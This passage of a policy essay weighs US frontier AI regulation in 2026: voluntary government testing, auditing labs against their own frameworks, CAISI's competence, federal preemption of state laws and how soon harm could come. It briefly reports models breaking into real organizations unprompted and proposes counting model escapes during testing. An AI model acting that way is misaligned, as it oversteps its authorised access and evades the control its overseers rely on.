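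According to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, by June 2026 Ball was arguing that the administration's testing program had quietly become an involuntary approval system, and that nobody knew what a lab had to do to get a model cleared. Ball wants government-certified auditors to check each lab against its own published safety framework, instead of having officials clear each model. ARI likewise called the restrictions on Anthropic's models and a request that OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6 a "de facto" licensing scheme.

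Auditing the company lets an auditor examine models that it uses internally and may never release, and no model has to wait for an official's approval. The disadvantage is that a lab with a weak framework could pass, which is why ARI wants the government to set the standards.

Other supporters of innovation have taken similar positions. The Center for Data Innovation's *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance* (2026) broadly backs the June draft but calls for stronger independent reviews and more transparency duties. Hammond praises the FRONTIER Act as "light-touch", although it would impose fines of up to $1 million a day. Hammond seems to use the label for rules that cover only a few companies and don't dictate how they build their models.

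Not everyone on this side has changed position. R Street's March essay calls for federal law to override state law on large frontier labs and models, but it proposes no federal safety duty to replace the state ones.

### Do developers' own incentives suffice?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said after the White House meeting that there is "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". Companies do have reasons to be careful, since a disaster would drive away customers and invite lawsuits. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack.

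A company can lose no more than it owns. If a company worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion in damage, the public would bear at least nine-tenths of the loss. Its managers would therefore have too little financial reason to prevent the largest disasters, even if they were honest and competent. Competition adds to the problem. According to emails that The New York Times obtained, OpenAI executives pushed for faster testing months before the Hugging Face attack, while staff concerns about security went unheeded.

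However, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, though no official is known to have ordered it to. One case can't show how developers usually behave, but internal records could. An auditor could check how often a company's safety staff advised delaying a release over the past two years and what managers did each time. Critics should put more trust in voluntary restraint if managers nearly always took the advice, including when a rival was about to launch. If managers usually overruled it, defenders should give up the claim that incentives are enough.

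### Can the government set good standards?

Safety researchers and advocates both have reason to doubt the reliance on voluntary measures. CAISI has had a tiny budget, and four people have led it since April, including its acting head. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models by private letter and has never published its technical case for doing so. The FRONTIER Act would leave most of the detailed rules to a new office that the bill hardly defines, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out.

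Industry proposals have the same gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's plan specifies preemption in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors the rest of the plan depends on. So it isn't obvious that leaving standards to companies would produce good ones any sooner.

Government testers have also done useful work. CAISI's staff, for example, found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI fixed within a day. A direct test of their competence would be to give the same unreleased models to CAISI, an outside laboratory and the developer's own team, without showing any of them the others' results. If CAISI found serious problems that the developer had missed, and its ratings mostly agreed with the outside laboratory's, the case for government standards would be much stronger. If the three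 teams disagreed widely, it would be too early to write a pass mark into law, whoever chose it. Disclosure and incident reporting would still make sense, because they don't depend on an agreed pass mark.

### How soon could serious harm come?

The signatories of the September letter see "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" in the most advanced systems. Defenders who want time to learn assume, often without saying so, that the country can wait a few years. If Congress had passed Ball's draft in late 2025, its learning period would have run until late 2028, spanning the release of Mythos and the Hugging Face attack, though developers would have had transparency duties throughout.

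The incidents of 2026 partly support both sides. Models broke into real organizations without anyone telling them to, which few defenders of waiting had planned for. But nobody was hurt, and the known financial damage was limited.

The strictest proposal isn't automatically the best choice if harm is close, because it may take effect too late. An agency might need two years to write detailed standards, while Congress could put a reporting duty into effect within months, so someone who expects a catastrophe in 2028 might reasonably prefer a modest law now to a better one in 2029.

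Researchers can get better evidence than forecasts for some of the dangers. They can have beginners attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble weapons work, some with a frontier model and some with only a search engine. If the model's users did hardly any better in repeated trials, waiting would be easier to defend, at least for biology, but if they succeeded several times as often, leaving safeguards up to each company would be hard to justify. For loss of control, the most useful figure would be the number of escapes per thousand hours of testing at companies that monitor equally closely, which nobody outside the companies can calculate without near-miss reports.

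### Would a weak law help or block a stronger one?

Critics are most divided on this question. Those who back the FRONTIER Act expect Congress to build on it. Brad Carson of ARI warned in Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor of state laws "into a federal ceiling", and Bullock thought the draft's preemption outweighed its merits. The Fortune op-ed *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) complains instead that lawmakers could let the fight over preemption block legislation the country needs.

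The states' experience suggests that a modest law can lead to stronger ones. After California passed SB 53, New York set a shorter reporting deadline, Illinois added audits, and California's governor asked for ideas on tougher rules. But each state could act on its own, whereas under a permanent federal ceiling every improvement would need a new act of Congress.

A weak federal law is therefore much less risky if it leaves states free to regulate, though it could still do some harm by making lawmakers feel they had dealt with the problem.

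Many defenders would reject a floor. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal AI law must be "a unifying, preemptive statute" because a patchwork of state laws would be costly and confusing. Conservatives are divided on preemption. Rep. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter" in June, according to the Washington Examiner.

Researchers could list the federal safety laws that override state rules for cars, drugs, chemicals and aircraft, then check how often Congress or an agency tightened them within five years, and whether it did so only after a disaster. Critics could accept preemption more easily if most of the laws became stricter without one, but if most stayed the same until people died, the demand for a floor would be much harder to dismiss.
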